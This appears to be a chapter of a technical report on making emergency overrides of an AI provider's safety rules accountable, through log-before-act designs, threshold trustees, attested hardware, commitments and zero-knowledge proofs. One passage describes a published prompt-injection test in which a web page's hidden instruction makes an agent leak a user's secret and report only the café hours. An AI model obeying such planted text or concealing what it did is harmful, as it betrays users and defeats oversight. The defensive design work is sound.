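The auditor cannot review an override that the company never entered in the log. She may discover the missing entry later by comparing the log with the servers' records, but by then the company has what it wanted. The parties can prevent this with log-before-act, which makes the action technically impossible until its log entry exists. In the deterrence example where a fifth of uses escaped the log, this would raise the expected penalty for misuse from 120 back to 150.

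The design works only for actions that need something the other parties can withhold, such as a key, a signature or an open network connection. For example, lifting the rule on malicious code can require a signature. The company can always switch off its own servers, so no such requirement can stop it from suspending the service. For that case, the auditor can run software that monitors the service from outside and raises an alarm if it stops responding without a log entry.

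### Transparent decryption

Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, explains the idea with a compromise he reached with his parents as a teenager. When he went out, he left a sealed envelope describing his plans. They could open it if he didn't come home, but he would know that they had. A digital file has no such seal, because anyone who holds the encrypted file and its key can read it without leaving a trace. Ryan therefore proposed keeping the key inside a hardware device that decrypts a file only when given proof that the request is in an append-only log.

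In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) divide the decryption key among several trustees in a method they call transparent decryption. Each trustee is a simple automatic program that stores its share of the key, its own signing key, and the most recent log root it has accepted.

Suppose that lifting rule 14, the rule against analysing malicious code, takes a secret credential. The company holds the credential only in encrypted form, and any three of five trustees can decrypt it. Ruth Hallam, the duty officer, would get it like this:

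1. She signs a request that names the encrypted credential, and sends it to the log with her short statement of reasons.
2. The log's operator adds the request. He returns the new root, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof that the new log extends the one the trustees last accepted.
3. Her computer sends the request, the new root and both proofs to the trustees.
4. Each trustee checks the proofs. If either is invalid, it does nothing.
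5. If both are valid, the trustee uses its key share to decrypt its part, returns the result and stores the new root.
6. Her computer combines the results from any three trustees to obtain the credential.

The key shares never leave the trustees, so decrypting anything else takes another entry.

Ryan's device has a second function that lets the auditor detect a split view between her and the trustees. She sends the device an unpredictable value, such as a random number, and the device signs it together with its stored root. She then checks that this root belongs to the log she has been reading. With five trustees, she has to ask three, because any three that helped to decrypt the credential must include at least one of those she asked.

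The operator might also refuse to show the auditor the log. Cheval and colleagues advise people who are refused the log to assume that someone has decrypted their data. The three parties could write the same presumption into their agreement, so that the company gains nothing by withholding the log.

### The formal proof and its assumptions

Cheval and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has no attacks. They showed that if an honest person encrypts a secret and anyone else later learns it, the honest person will find the request in the log, provided she can read the log and its proofs are valid. The attacker in their model runs the log, makes the requests and controls the network.

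Earlier analyses of such protocols treated the log as a plain list or a trusted database. Modelling the Merkle tree in full can keep ProVerif running forever, so Cheval and colleagues first listed seven properties that the log needs, such as keeping existing entries as it grows, and used ProVerif to check that hash chains and Merkle trees have them. They then proved the protocol secure for any log with those properties. The models run in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

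The proof assumes that the trustees behave correctly and that nobody can break the encryption, hashes or signatures. It models a trustee that holds the whole key, so it does not cover the three-of-five arrangement. The basic protocol does not check who is making a request, so an intruder could enter one in the log and obtain the credential. The log would then show that someone had used the credential, but not who. The trustees should therefore also check Hallam's signature.

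The least obvious assumption is that whoever encrypted the secret was honest. If the company created the credential and kept an unencrypted copy, it does not need the trustees to use it. The auditor should supervise when any such secret is created, or the trustees should generate it together so that no single party ever holds it.

### Releasing a secret or signing every time

*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) uses a similar check to protect phone backups. People can remember only a short PIN, so the provider has to stop thieves from trying every possible one. The phone splits the backup's key into 40 shares and encrypts each for a different hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys in the provider's data centre. Half the shares are enough to recover the key. To restore a backup, the phone asks the provider to log the attempt and sends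 the inclusion proof to the modules, which return their shares only if the proof is valid. They accept only one logged attempt per user, or a small fixed number. The owner can also check the log for attempts by somebody else.

The provider updates SafetyPin's log about every ten minutes. Someone downloading an entire phone backup will hardly notice the wait, but in Hallam's emergency the intruders' program would encrypt another 2,000 files during it, so the override's log has to update immediately.

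After a recovery, each module destroys its ability to decrypt that backup again, so a thief who later breaks into the modules cannot use them to decrypt it. But the phone now has the key, and the modules cannot control how the phone uses it.

*Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Larch, a system for logging in to websites. Larch splits each login secret between the user's computer and a log service, so that neither can log in alone. The service contributes its half only if it receives an encrypted record of which site the user is visiting. If the site uses FIDO2, the standard behind physical security keys, every login needs a new signature made with both halves and so leaves a record. If the site uses passwords, the two halves produce the password itself. A thief who has obtained the password once can use it again without the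 log service, so Larch guarantees a record only of the thief's first login.

The credential for lifting rule 14 can be reused, like a password, so after one genuine emergency the company could keep it and lift the rule whenever it liked. The trustees should therefore sign each change separately and release nothing reusable. This still fails if the officer can use the first change to create another way in. Dauterman and colleagues note that an attacker who gets into an account can often add their own login credentials, so an override must not let the officer create new administrators or keys.

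CALYPSO (2018), a system for sharing private data over blockchains, separates the decision about access from custody of the secret. According to *sAVSS* (2018), which presents a rival design, CALYPSO needs a separate group of servers for each task, and the data's owner has to fix the access policy in advance. A fixed policy is mostly an advantage for an override, because the company cannot widen the officer's powers during an emergency, though *sAVSS* treats it as a drawback. The policy should name a role rather than a person, because the officer on duty may have changed since it was written.

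### Trusted hardware in place of human trustees

A human trustee may be asleep, or may start judging the emergency. Cheval and colleagues suggest automatic trustees run by organisations with a good reputation, such as charities. The other parties then need to verify that each trustee runs the agreed program, which they can do with remote attestation.

Some processors, including certain models from Intel and AMD, can run a program in memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a built-in key, which the manufacturer has certified. The auditor compares the hash with that of the version she reviewed. If the two match and the signature is valid, she knows that the reviewed version is running, even on a machine in the company's data centre.

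*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses such hardware to avoid relying on outside trustees. In its system, CORDE, an AI agent runs in protected memory. The surrounding software holds back any user data being sent out until a log on separate protected machines confirms that it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. Confirmation took 43 milliseconds on average in tests, much faster than any person could respond.

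Attestation identifies the program but not the log it writes to. A provider could run two copies of the approved log software, record everything in one and show users the other, and both copies would pass attestation. To prevent this, Shiina and colleagues have the log generate its own key pair inside the protected hardware. Users check that the agent's software is tied to that key, and later check that the same key signed the records they read.

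Users still have to trust the manufacturer, the people who reviewed the code, and the hardware's ability to resist tampering by an operator with physical access to it. CORDE also relies on the operator being unable to copy the log's protected state or restore an earlier version of it. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) proposes keeping a copy of the log on each of several protected machines and comparing their outputs, which works if at least one machine is uncompromised. Key shares need stricter separation. If three shares are enough to reconstruct the key and one manufacturer's processors hold three of them, a single design flaw could expose the whole key. Five trustees therefore need processors from at least three manufacturers, with no more than two trustees per manufacturer.

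### Weights, configuration changes and gateways

The entry has to describe the action precisely. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a key server that creates a log entry before every signature or decryption, but each entry contains only the time and the name of the key. An auditor would learn that the key had signed something at 3.10, but not whether the signature had lifted one rule for three accounts or every rule for every customer.

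The trustees should therefore act only if the request matches the entry exactly. The broker that He and Yu designed similarly compares the operation, target and parameters, so an agent with permission to restart a service cannot use that permission to delete a database.

**Unlocking the weights** always needs prior consent, and log-before-act can enforce this. The trustees decrypt the key to the weights only if the log contains both the company's request and a signed approval from the auditor or the agency. The entry should include the hash of the encrypted file, the purpose, and the identity and software of the machine that will receive the key. The trustees then encrypt their answers so only this machine can read them.

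Their control ends once the machine has the key. The log will contain one entry however many copies of the weights the machine makes, and an expiry time in that entry has no effect on the copies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Such chips could stop a thief from running stolen weights on them, but the thief could look for unrestricted chips. O'Gara and colleagues also say that protecting chips against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers needs further research.

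**Signing a configuration change** covers restoring an earlier version of the model and lifting a safety restriction. The servers accept a new configuration file only with the trustees' joint signature, and the trustees sign only a file whose hash is in the log. The entry should name the servers and include an expiry time and a unique number. Otherwise, the company could keep Hallam's signed file and install it again in May. The entry should also contain the hash of the configuration being replaced, because a change that was safe on Sunday may be dangerous after an update on Monday. He and Yu's broker likewise rejects a change if the system has altered too much since approval.

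Once the trustees sign, they cannot influence what the incident team asks the model during the next four hours. They also depend on the servers to restore the rule on time. Someone with full control of a server could turn back its clock or remove the signature check. Regular attestation would reveal altered software, but the clock needs a separate check against an outside time source.

Opening a gateway lets an AI agent use outside tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. If the log entry is only "gateway open from 3.10 to 7.10", a reviewer can't tell what passed through the gateway. Each request needs its own entry that records the request's contents, recipient and reason, as in CORDE.

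Shiina and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that knows a user's secret. The user asks for a café's opening hours, and the web page the agent consults contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeys, then reports only the opening hours. CORDE does not stop the leak, but its log contains the outgoing request, so the user can find out about the leak.

They also ran an agent on 723 simulated tasks involving services such as Amazon and Spotify. All 13,402 requests that reached the tools matched log entries one to one, and when they deliberately made logging fail, the requests did not go out. Logging added about 0.8 seconds to tasks that took 154 seconds on average, or roughly 0.5 per cent. The percentage is small partly because the model took up nearly all the time. If a faster model finished each task in 15 seconds, the same delay would add about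 5 per cent.

Once a request has gone out, nobody can recall the data or a payment, and the log does not control what the recipient does next. A dishonest provider could also log a message in a code that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid this because it leaves evidence, but that assumption is weaker for a company that expects to make millions from one night's misuse. The reviewers should be able to demand the readable text and treat a refusal as misuse.

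### Three trustees out of five

If any three of the five trustees are enough, the override fails only when at least three are unavailable. Suppose each is available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of failure is then

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

which is about 0.001 per cent, so the override works about 99.999 per cent of the time.

When a change needs three of five trustees to sign, any three can collude to sign it without a log entry, because the signature needs only their shares. Any three can also block the action by refusing, because only two trustees remain. In general, if the action needs *k* of *n* trustees, *k* can bypass the log and *n* − *k* + 1 can block the action. The table shows these numbers for five trustees.

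| Trustees required | Needed to bypass the log | Needed to block the action | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

Requiring four trustees instead of three makes secret overrides harder, but it also lets any two trustees block a legitimate one. The table's availability figures are also optimistic because they leave out shared failures. If a network failure cuts off all five trustees in one emergency out of 1,000, the three-of-five override fails about 100 times as often as the table shows.

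Blocking matters because trustees are not supposed to give consent. They check only whether the officer on duty signed the request, whether the entry is in the log, and whether the scope and duration are within the limits, not whether the attack is real. If the auditor controlled three trustees and told them to refuse whenever she found the reason unconvincing, the company would again need her permission in an emergency, which the override is meant to avoid.

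A trustee can regain a veto less openly through a vague rule. If the record must contain "sufficient evidence", the trustee can refuse in almost any case. The rule should instead require something a program can check, such as the hashes of two alarm reports. The trustees should also sign every refusal and name the check that failed.

An operator who wants to block an override can switch his trustee off and blame the network. The parties can discourage this by sending test requests that look like real ones until the trustee has answered. If a trustee answers 99 per cent of tests but misses two real overrides in a row, the chance of this happening through independent faults is 1 in 10,000. The attack itself might have cut the trustee off, so the parties should check its connection records before accusing anyone.

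It is better for the company, the auditor and the agency to run one trustee each and for two outside organisations to run the others. Then no two of the three parties can bypass the log or block an override on their own. If the auditor and the agency each ran two trustees and the company ran one, the company and the auditor could together bypass the log without the agency's knowledge. In Larch's basic design, by contrast, the log service alone can block every login by refusing to take part, because each login needs both halves of the secret. Dauterman and colleagues suggest spreading the log service's role over several services.

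### When does a log entry exist?

When a program writes a record, the computer often keeps it in memory for a moment before storing it on disk. If a trustee signs during that moment and the power fails, the action will have happened but its record will be lost. The trustees therefore need to know that the entry is in durable storage before they sign.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that answers each request with a signed receipt stating whether the record is durable. On a single computer handling four requests at a time, a receipt without durable storage took a median of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for storage raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,200 records a second to about 240. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the log.

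The wait is trivial for an override. Hallam acted 12 minutes after the first alarm, so another 16 milliseconds would have made no difference. The wait matters more if the parties log every privileged command on the system. At 240 records a second, recording a million commands would take well over an hour, compared with about 37 seconds without the wait. The parties can require durable receipts for overrides and gateway requests and accept a small risk of losing log entries for routine commands.

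Beshane's receipts cover storage on only one machine, so they do not protect against a fire, or against an intruder with full control of the machine who replaces the log with an older copy. The trustees should therefore wait for receipts from at least two of four storage sites, each run by a different organisation. Any two should be enough, because if a receipt from the auditor's server were compulsory, she could block an override by unplugging it.

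A crash between the entry and the action can also leave a record of something that never happened. In He and Yu's design, the broker writes a separate record of the outcome. If the broker crashes when it may already have sent the command, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. The same rule would suit Hallam, who would file a second request. The servers' outcome records would show the reviewers that only one change took effect.

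### When the log is down

Every extra condition is another thing that can fail. If the trustees accept only tree heads that five of seven witnesses have signed, and each witness is available 99 per cent of the time, too few will be available in about one attempt in 30,000. A single log server that works 99.9 per cent of the time fails in one attempt in 1,000. The server would cause nearly all the independent failures, so adding a second server with a copy of the log would help far more than adding a sixth trustee.

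Intruders may also disable the log. The parties have to decide whether the override should then fail closed, meaning that no action goes ahead without a log entry. CORDE fails closed, and the broker by He and Yu refuses changes when it cannot reach the service that lists cancelled certificates. In CORDE, a severe enough crash can also destroy the log's keys, after which users cannot retrieve and verify the old records. The full copies kept by the auditor and the agency would limit that loss.

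The alternative is a sealed local record. The parties install a tamper-resistant device in the data centre that can sign one change without contacting the log or the trustees. Hallam enters her record, and the device stores it, numbers it and signs the change. When the log is working again, the company must enter the record in it within an hour. The device will not sign anything else until it receives an inclusion proof for the first record.

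A company might be tempted to cut its own network connection, use the device and then destroy it. The device should send a regular signal to the auditor, who can investigate if the signal stops. If the device or its record disappears, the company should forfeit its bond unless it can show it was not responsible.

The sealed record suits action (b), restoring an earlier version of the model, because the device can hold a list of approved versions and the other parties can reverse the change. For action (c), lifting the rule on malicious code, failing closed is probably better. In the earlier estimate, an override that needed to replace only one missing answer prevented $400,000 of damage a year. If the log is down in 1 per cent of those emergencies, failing closed costs $4,000 a year, and if intruders disable the log in half of them, it costs $200,000. A local device would also cost $200,000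 a year if it led to one extra misuse every 25 years, with $5 million of harm each time. But if the company normally needs consent from both the auditor and the agency, the override prevents $7.6 million of damage a year, and losing half of that would probably justify a local device for action (c) as well.

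## Keep the justification confidential and still checkable

Publishing the full record of Ruth Hallam's override at 3.10 could help intruders, and other records might contain customers' files, trade secrets about the model, or intelligence from the agency. But if the company keeps its reason secret, outsiders have only its word that it had one. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues warn in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (2018) that people entrusted with data can use secrecy meant for privacy to cover up lies.

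Several cryptographic tools ease this conflict. The simplest only stops the company from changing its reason later, while the most powerful lets outsiders check parts of a record they cannot read.

### Why a short reason needs a random string

A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden text. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a lockbox because nobody can read or change the message once it is inside. Hallam could publish a commitment to her reason in March and open it in June, and anyone could then check that the company had not rewritten the reason in between.

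A plain hash would reveal any later change to the text but might not keep the text secret. Suppose the company publishes the hash of "Unknown program on server 31", and an intruder knows that the company has 500 servers and that its form lists 20 kinds of emergency. The intruder then has only 500 × 20 = 10,000 sentences to try, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second to find the one that matches the published hash.

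The remedy is to add a long random string, *r*, before hashing:

*C* = hash(reason, *r*)

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for secret court orders that uses a string of 256 random bits. The intruder would also have to guess this string, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. To open the commitment, Hallam reveals the reason and the string, and anyone can then recompute *C*. She cannot substitute another reason without changing the hash.

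Log entries need the same protection. In the eight-entry tree, the inclusion proof for entry 6 contained the hash of entry 5, so anyone who received that proof could test guesses about entry 5. The company should also commit to each field of the record separately, with a new random string for each one. It can then show the agency the alarm reports without revealing the customers' names.

### Named readers and a release date

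If the company loses the random string, or claims to have lost it, nobody can open the commitment. Hallam's computer should therefore encrypt the record and its strings to named reviewers before the override takes effect. The auditor decrypts them, recomputes the commitments and compares them with the log, because otherwise the company could show her one reason and commit to another. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) has auditors report any entry they cannot decrypt as invalid, and the same rule would suit overrides.

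A reviewer might also leak what she reads. For the most sensitive fields, the parties can use the transparent decryption that Cheval and colleagues describe, in which trustees decrypt a field only after someone has logged a request for it. If a customer's name leaked, the log would show who had asked to decrypt it.

The public can read the record once the company has repaired the weakness that the intruders used, but somebody has to remember to release it. Stephen Smith, a US federal magistrate judge whose work inspired the system by Frankle and colleagues, found that courts forget many of the orders they seal, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. That system makes the judge publish the date when the seal expires so the public knows when to ask for the order, though the judge can still refuse the request.

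The company should not have that power over its own record. The auditor, who already holds the random strings, could release the record after 90 days unless she and the agency agree to delay it. They would log the new date and their reason for the delay. Some fields, such as customers' names, may have to stay secret permanently.

### Totals that hide individual cases

Published totals can show whether overrides are becoming more common without describing any of them. With secure multiparty computation, several companies can publish a joint total without revealing their individual counts. Suppose three companies used their overrides 4, 1 and 7 times last year. Each company splits its count into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two companies.

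| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| Company B | −5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Company C | 6 | 11 | −10 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | −3 | 12 |

Each company publishes only the sum of its column, and the three sums add up to 12. As with a split key, the arithmetic wraps around so that a single part reveals nothing. But if A and B share their figures, they can subtract them from the total and learn C's. The method therefore works better with thirty companies than with three.

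It also relies on the companies to enter true figures. VAMS, a system by Hicks and colleagues, lets the public recompute a total from disguised records. It borrows from a voting scheme in which each voter casts three ballots. The auditor turns every record into three shares and puts an "urgent" mark on two of them if the request was urgent, or on one if it was not. With *N* records and *M* marks, the number of urgent requests is *M* − *N*, so 1,300 marks on 1,000 records mean 300 urgent requests. People can check that the shares for records about their own data are included.

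The shares hide less when there are few records, because an attacker has fewer combinations to consider. Hicks and colleagues calculated how many attributes a record can safely include if the attacker already knows one of its shares. For the chance of reconstructing the record to stay below 1 in 10,000, it can include at most 14 attributes with 10,000 people and 3 with ten people. A company with four overrides a year has too few records for this method.

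### Proving that a hidden record obeys the rules

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can convince outsiders that a hidden record satisfies a stated rule while revealing nothing else about it. Take the four-hour limit. Hallam's override began at 3.10, or 190 minutes after midnight, and would expire at 7.10, or 430 minutes. The company can hide each number *m* in a Pedersen commitment:

*C* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ

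Here *g* and *h* are public numbers, *r* is random, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Nobody may know which power of *g* equals *h*, or they could open a commitment to a different number. Dividing the second commitment by the first gives a commitment to the difference, because

*g*⁴³⁰ ÷ *g*¹⁹⁰ = *g*²⁴⁰,

and the powers of *h* combine in the same way. The company then adds a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden difference lies between 0 and 240. Outsiders learn that the override was set to last no more than four hours, but not when it began. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for holding companies in a supply chain to account, uses the same combination to check whether a company's outputs exceed its inputs without revealing either quantity.

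Similar proofs can show that one of the authorised duty officers signed the record, without revealing which one, and that the action was on the permitted list. They are also useful when even the auditor should not see the data. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) suggests using them to check that an organisation still holds data it is supposed to keep. The auditor could use them to check that the company had not deleted customers' files that might later serve as evidence.

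The rules themselves may be secret. Goldwasser and Park (2017) propose a public record-keeping system for government agencies that act under secret laws. The system lets anyone verify that a hidden record obeys a hidden rule, and it prevents backdating. In one variant, an entity pays a fee that depends on its hidden records, such as a fine for breaking a regulation. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) similarly describes how someone can commit to a hidden rule and later prove that public statements follow it.

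Such proofs cannot show that the rule is good, since every record would satisfy a rule that permits everything. The parties should publish the rules for the override and hide only details that would help an intruder, such as the exact activity that sets off an alarm. The auditor and the agency should read the hidden part and sign the commitment to it.

### Secret surveillance orders

Frankle and colleagues combined several of these tools for US surveillance orders, which courts often seal so that suspects do not learn of them. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests for user data from US law enforcement agencies. The system has four kinds of participant: judges, law enforcement agencies, technology companies and the public. It works like this:

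1. A judge approves a request and posts a commitment to the order in a public log, along with the date when its seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the technology company. It posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The technology company checks the order and the agency's log entry, and supplies the data. It posts a commitment to the data and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
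4. Members of the public check the proofs and can ask for the order when the seal expires.

In the same year, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, he could not have produced a valid proof for a forged order, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

Each proof in the prototype was 287 bytes. The agency could prove that its request matched one particular order, and others could check this proof in a few milliseconds. To hide which judge had approved the request, it could instead prove that the request matched one of 1,000 orders, which took about a third of a second to check. Producing a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. That is fast enough for a court, but Hallam would lose another 400 files in two minutes. She should send the record itself to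 the trustees' automatic programs, and the company can produce proofs for the public later.

The prototype also added up judges' figures, which took nearly eight minutes when 300 simulated judges shared the work equally. When the judges instead sent parts of their figures to twelve appeal courts, those courts could add up the figures of 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded some limit took tens of minutes in the larger tests. All the tests used random data on a single computer. MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the team worked, quotes Judge Smith's hope that courts would adopt such oversight once the "proof of concept becomes reality".

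The design assumes that judges log every order correctly, though they may forget to unseal some. It can handle a dishonest agency or technology company because each can report the other. If they collude, they can leave the log empty. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who can ask for the log entries when the data becomes evidence.

The proofs also depend on a preparation step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so Frankle and colleagues suggest that several reputable institutions carry out the step together, which prevents forgery as long as one of them is honest. Ben-Sasson and colleagues argue that public trust requires proof systems without this step. The parties to an override distrust one another, so they should probably use one of those systems.

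A more important difference is that Hallam's case has nobody in the judge's role. The company writes the record, uses the override and produces the proof, and there may never be a trial. Log-before-act prevents the company from leaving the log empty, but the company can still enter a false reason.

### Customers' data and device logs

VAMS is closer to an override because its reviewers examine requests after the fact. British authorities make about 750,000 requests a year for communications data, such as who called whom. Hicks and colleagues note that no outsider reviews these requests when they are made, and that the authorities complete the paperwork for urgent ones afterwards. An independent commissioner audits the requests later.

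VAMS would also let people look for requests about themselves. The police and the telephone company each have an identifier for a customer, and she knows both. The system gives every request a label computed from the two identifiers and a counter. The customer computes the labels for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looks each one up until she finds no entry. The labels look random to anyone else. Short identifiers bring back the guessing problem, though. If both were six-digit numbers, a fast computer could try all million million pairs within a day, so Hicks and colleagues recommend long random identifiers and a deliberately slow calculation.

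The two VAMS prototypes could log 40 and 102 requests a second on small rented servers, while the British figures amount to one request every nine seconds in working hours. A hospital with files on server 31 could use such a system to learn that the incident team had opened them, without learning which other customers the attack affected. However, VAMS assumes that whoever requests data does not collude with whoever holds it. In an override, the company both requests and holds the data, so the parties would have to make it impossible to access customers' files without creating a log entry.

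The auditor also needs the detailed logs of what the incident team did, and these may be full of customers' names and addresses. *Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) protects such details in logs from phones and other devices. The device first replaces each email address, for example, with a keyed hash, a pseudonym that is the same each time the address appears but that nobody can compute without a secret key. The device then encrypts the pseudonym with a key that changes daily. An investigator who receives the daily keys can see that the same address appears at 3.12 and 3.40, but not whose it is.

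In a test on 30.3 million log entries, Proteus increased storage by 2.4 per cent. On three Android devices it added a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message. Goutam and colleagues simulated the hardware meant to protect the secret key, because no suitable Android interface was available. Anyone who extracts that key can test guesses as easily as with a plain hash. Proteus also leaves unprotected any personal detail that its software fails to recognise.

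The investigator's access runs from a chosen date to the day of the grant. If the auditor received the keys on 21 March for an override on the 14th, she could also follow the same pseudonyms through the week in between. For an override, the company should use hourly keys and hand over only those for the hours under review.

### What timing and frequency give away

The timing of encrypted entries can reveal a lot. If the public log usually stays the same for months and gains an entry at 3.10, the intruders learn that someone has noticed them. Frankle and colleagues describe the same danger in a quiet district, where a single commitment by a local judge might warn a criminal organisation. They suggest that the judge could sign anonymously as a member of a larger group of courts, but this would not help a company with its own log.

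The company can hide the time by adding an entry of the same size every ten seconds, whether or not anything has happened. A real record goes in the next entry, and the other entries contain encrypted blanks, which the auditor's software can recognise after decrypting them. Hallam would wait at most ten seconds, during which the intruders' program would encrypt about 33 files. At 4 kilobytes per entry, the log would grow by about 13 gigabytes a year. Evidence too long for an entry can stay outside the log, with only its commitment in the entry.

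Every entry must be the same size because an entry's length can also hint at its contents. Frankle and colleagues recommend padding texts for the same reason, while Proteus leaves times, message categories and sizes visible. Blank entries can't hide everything either. If Hallam suspends the service, its users will notice within minutes, so there is little point in hiding when she did it.

The more often a company publishes override totals, the more each total can reveal about individual overrides. If the company reports one override for malicious code in March, an intruder who was active that month can guess that it concerned him. An annual total reveals less, as does a combined total for many companies. But someone who compares the combined totals from before and after a company joined may be able to work out that company's figure.

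### What each party sees, and when

The table shows a possible schedule for Hallam's override on 14 March, assuming she also relied on a secret agency warning that the auditor is not allowed to read.

| When | Public | Auditor | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 03.10 | An entry that looks like all the others | Hallam's record, with pseudonyms for customers and a commitment to the warning | Hallam's record, without customers' data or trade secrets |
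| By 15 March | Nothing new | Her full account, the alarm reports and the incident team's logs with pseudonyms | Her full account and the alarm reports |
| 13 April | That an override took place, with proofs of its form, scope and signer | The same proofs | The same proofs |
| 12 June | The record, without customers' data, trade secrets or intelligence | A list of what remains secret, with reasons | The same list |

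When the agency sends its warning, it should sign and log the commitment to it. The auditor can then check that the warning existed before 3.10, but not that it justified the override. If intruders are still in the system in April, the auditor and the agency can agree to postpone the dates for public disclosure.

### A valid proof of a false emergency

The proofs the public receives in April would show that the record has the required fields, that a duty officer signed it, and that no one exceeded the permitted scope. They would be just as valid if the company had staged the attack. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches what happened.

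The parties can make a false reason harder to invent by requiring the stated reason to cite evidence from someone else. One of the two monitoring systems, which already reports directly to the auditor, could also log a signed commitment to each alarm as it sounds. The company would then have to prove that Hallam's record cites an alarm from before 3.10, and could do so without revealing which one. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a sender signs a commitment to the data it sends so that the recipient cannot later claim to have received something else.

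This would stop the company from inventing an alarm afterwards, but the company could still set one off by running its own program on server 31 and letting it encrypt some worthless files. Only someone who examines the server and the program might find out. Proofs can expose nearly every record that breaks a formal rule, but they do not change *k*, the chance that reviewers recognise misuse, when the emergency is well staged.

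### When only insiders may read the reason

If the agency asked the company to lift the rule, and the whole reason is intelligence that only the agency's staff may read, the agency would be reviewing its own request, and the auditor would have only a commitment and a valid proof. The US court that oversees national security surveillance has a similar problem. According to Frankle and colleagues, it has voiced concern that it cannot independently assess whether agencies comply with its orders. Their system could prove to the court that the agencies' documented actions comply, but the agencies would still write many of the documents.

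If insiders recognised only 5 per cent of misuses, instead of the 30 per cent in the earlier example, the expected penalty would fall from 150 to 25, well below the gain of 100. The sanction would have to rise from 1,000 to more than 4,000 to deter the same misuse, and insiders may be reluctant to impose any sanction.

The parties should therefore arrange security clearance for at least two people at the auditor before they allow the override, since clearance can take months. If the law prevents this, a judge or an inspector from outside the agency could read the reason instead. If no independent person may read the reason, it should not count as a justification. Hallam could still suspend the service based on the alarms, but lifting the rule on secret grounds alone would need the auditor's prior consent.

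## Review each use and act on the finding

The auditor and the agency now hold Ruth Hallam's record of the override at 3.10, and at least one independent person may read all of it. The parties still need a procedure for deciding whether she used the power properly, with a named lead reviewer and a deadline for each step.

### From the first alert to a written finding

For Hallam's override on Sunday 14 March, the review could go as follows:

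1. At 03.10, the log sends her record to the auditor's and the agency's servers, which page their staff until someone acknowledges it.
2. From that moment, nobody may delete anything connected with the override. The company suspends the automatic deletion of its logs and copies the disks of the affected servers before its engineers wipe them.
3. By 03.10 on Monday, Hallam submits her full account.
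4. By 03.10 on Wednesday, the reviewers make a first decision. They check the record against the four conditions of the trigger, reverse anything that should not continue, and decide whether the company may keep the override in the meantime.
5. By 13 April, they finish a fuller inquiry. They examine the program from server 31, question Hallam, and compare what the incident team asked the model with the permitted scope.
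6. They enter a signed finding in the log, with their reasons, any dissent and any sanction.

Immediate notice can end an override early. If the auditor wakes at 3.40, while the rule is still lifted, the company can ask for her consent as usual. If she refuses, the override should stop unless the agency consents, because its only purpose was to substitute for a missing answer.

The reviewers need two deadlines because they can check alarms and phone calls in a day or two, but may need weeks to find out whether the company itself planted the program. A single early deadline would force them to guess about Hallam's honesty, and a single late one would leave a bad change in place for a month.

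### Three laws that let officials act first

Governments have written similar procedures into surveillance law. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally requires a court order before the government eavesdrops on suspected foreign agents. In an emergency, under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General may authorise the surveillance before getting an order but must tell a judge at once.

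British warrants to intercept messages or hack devices normally need the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets an urgent warrant take effect without this approval, but its section *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* (2018) sets a deadline for the commissioner to decide afterwards whether to approve it.

The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for police who use AI to identify people in public places in real time, for instance by their faces. Article 5 normally requires prior authorisation for each use, in the copy published by the compliance company Prighter.

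| | FISA emergency orders | UK urgent warrants | EU urgent biometric identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The government applies within 7 days | The commissioner decides by the end of the third working day after issue | The police apply within 24 hours |
| Same deadline for an override at 03.10 on Sunday 14 March | 03.10 on 21 March | End of 18 March, because 17 March is a bank holiday in Northern Ireland | 03.10 on 15 March |
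| Reviewer | A judge of the FISA court | A Judicial Commissioner | A judge, or an independent authority whose decision is binding |
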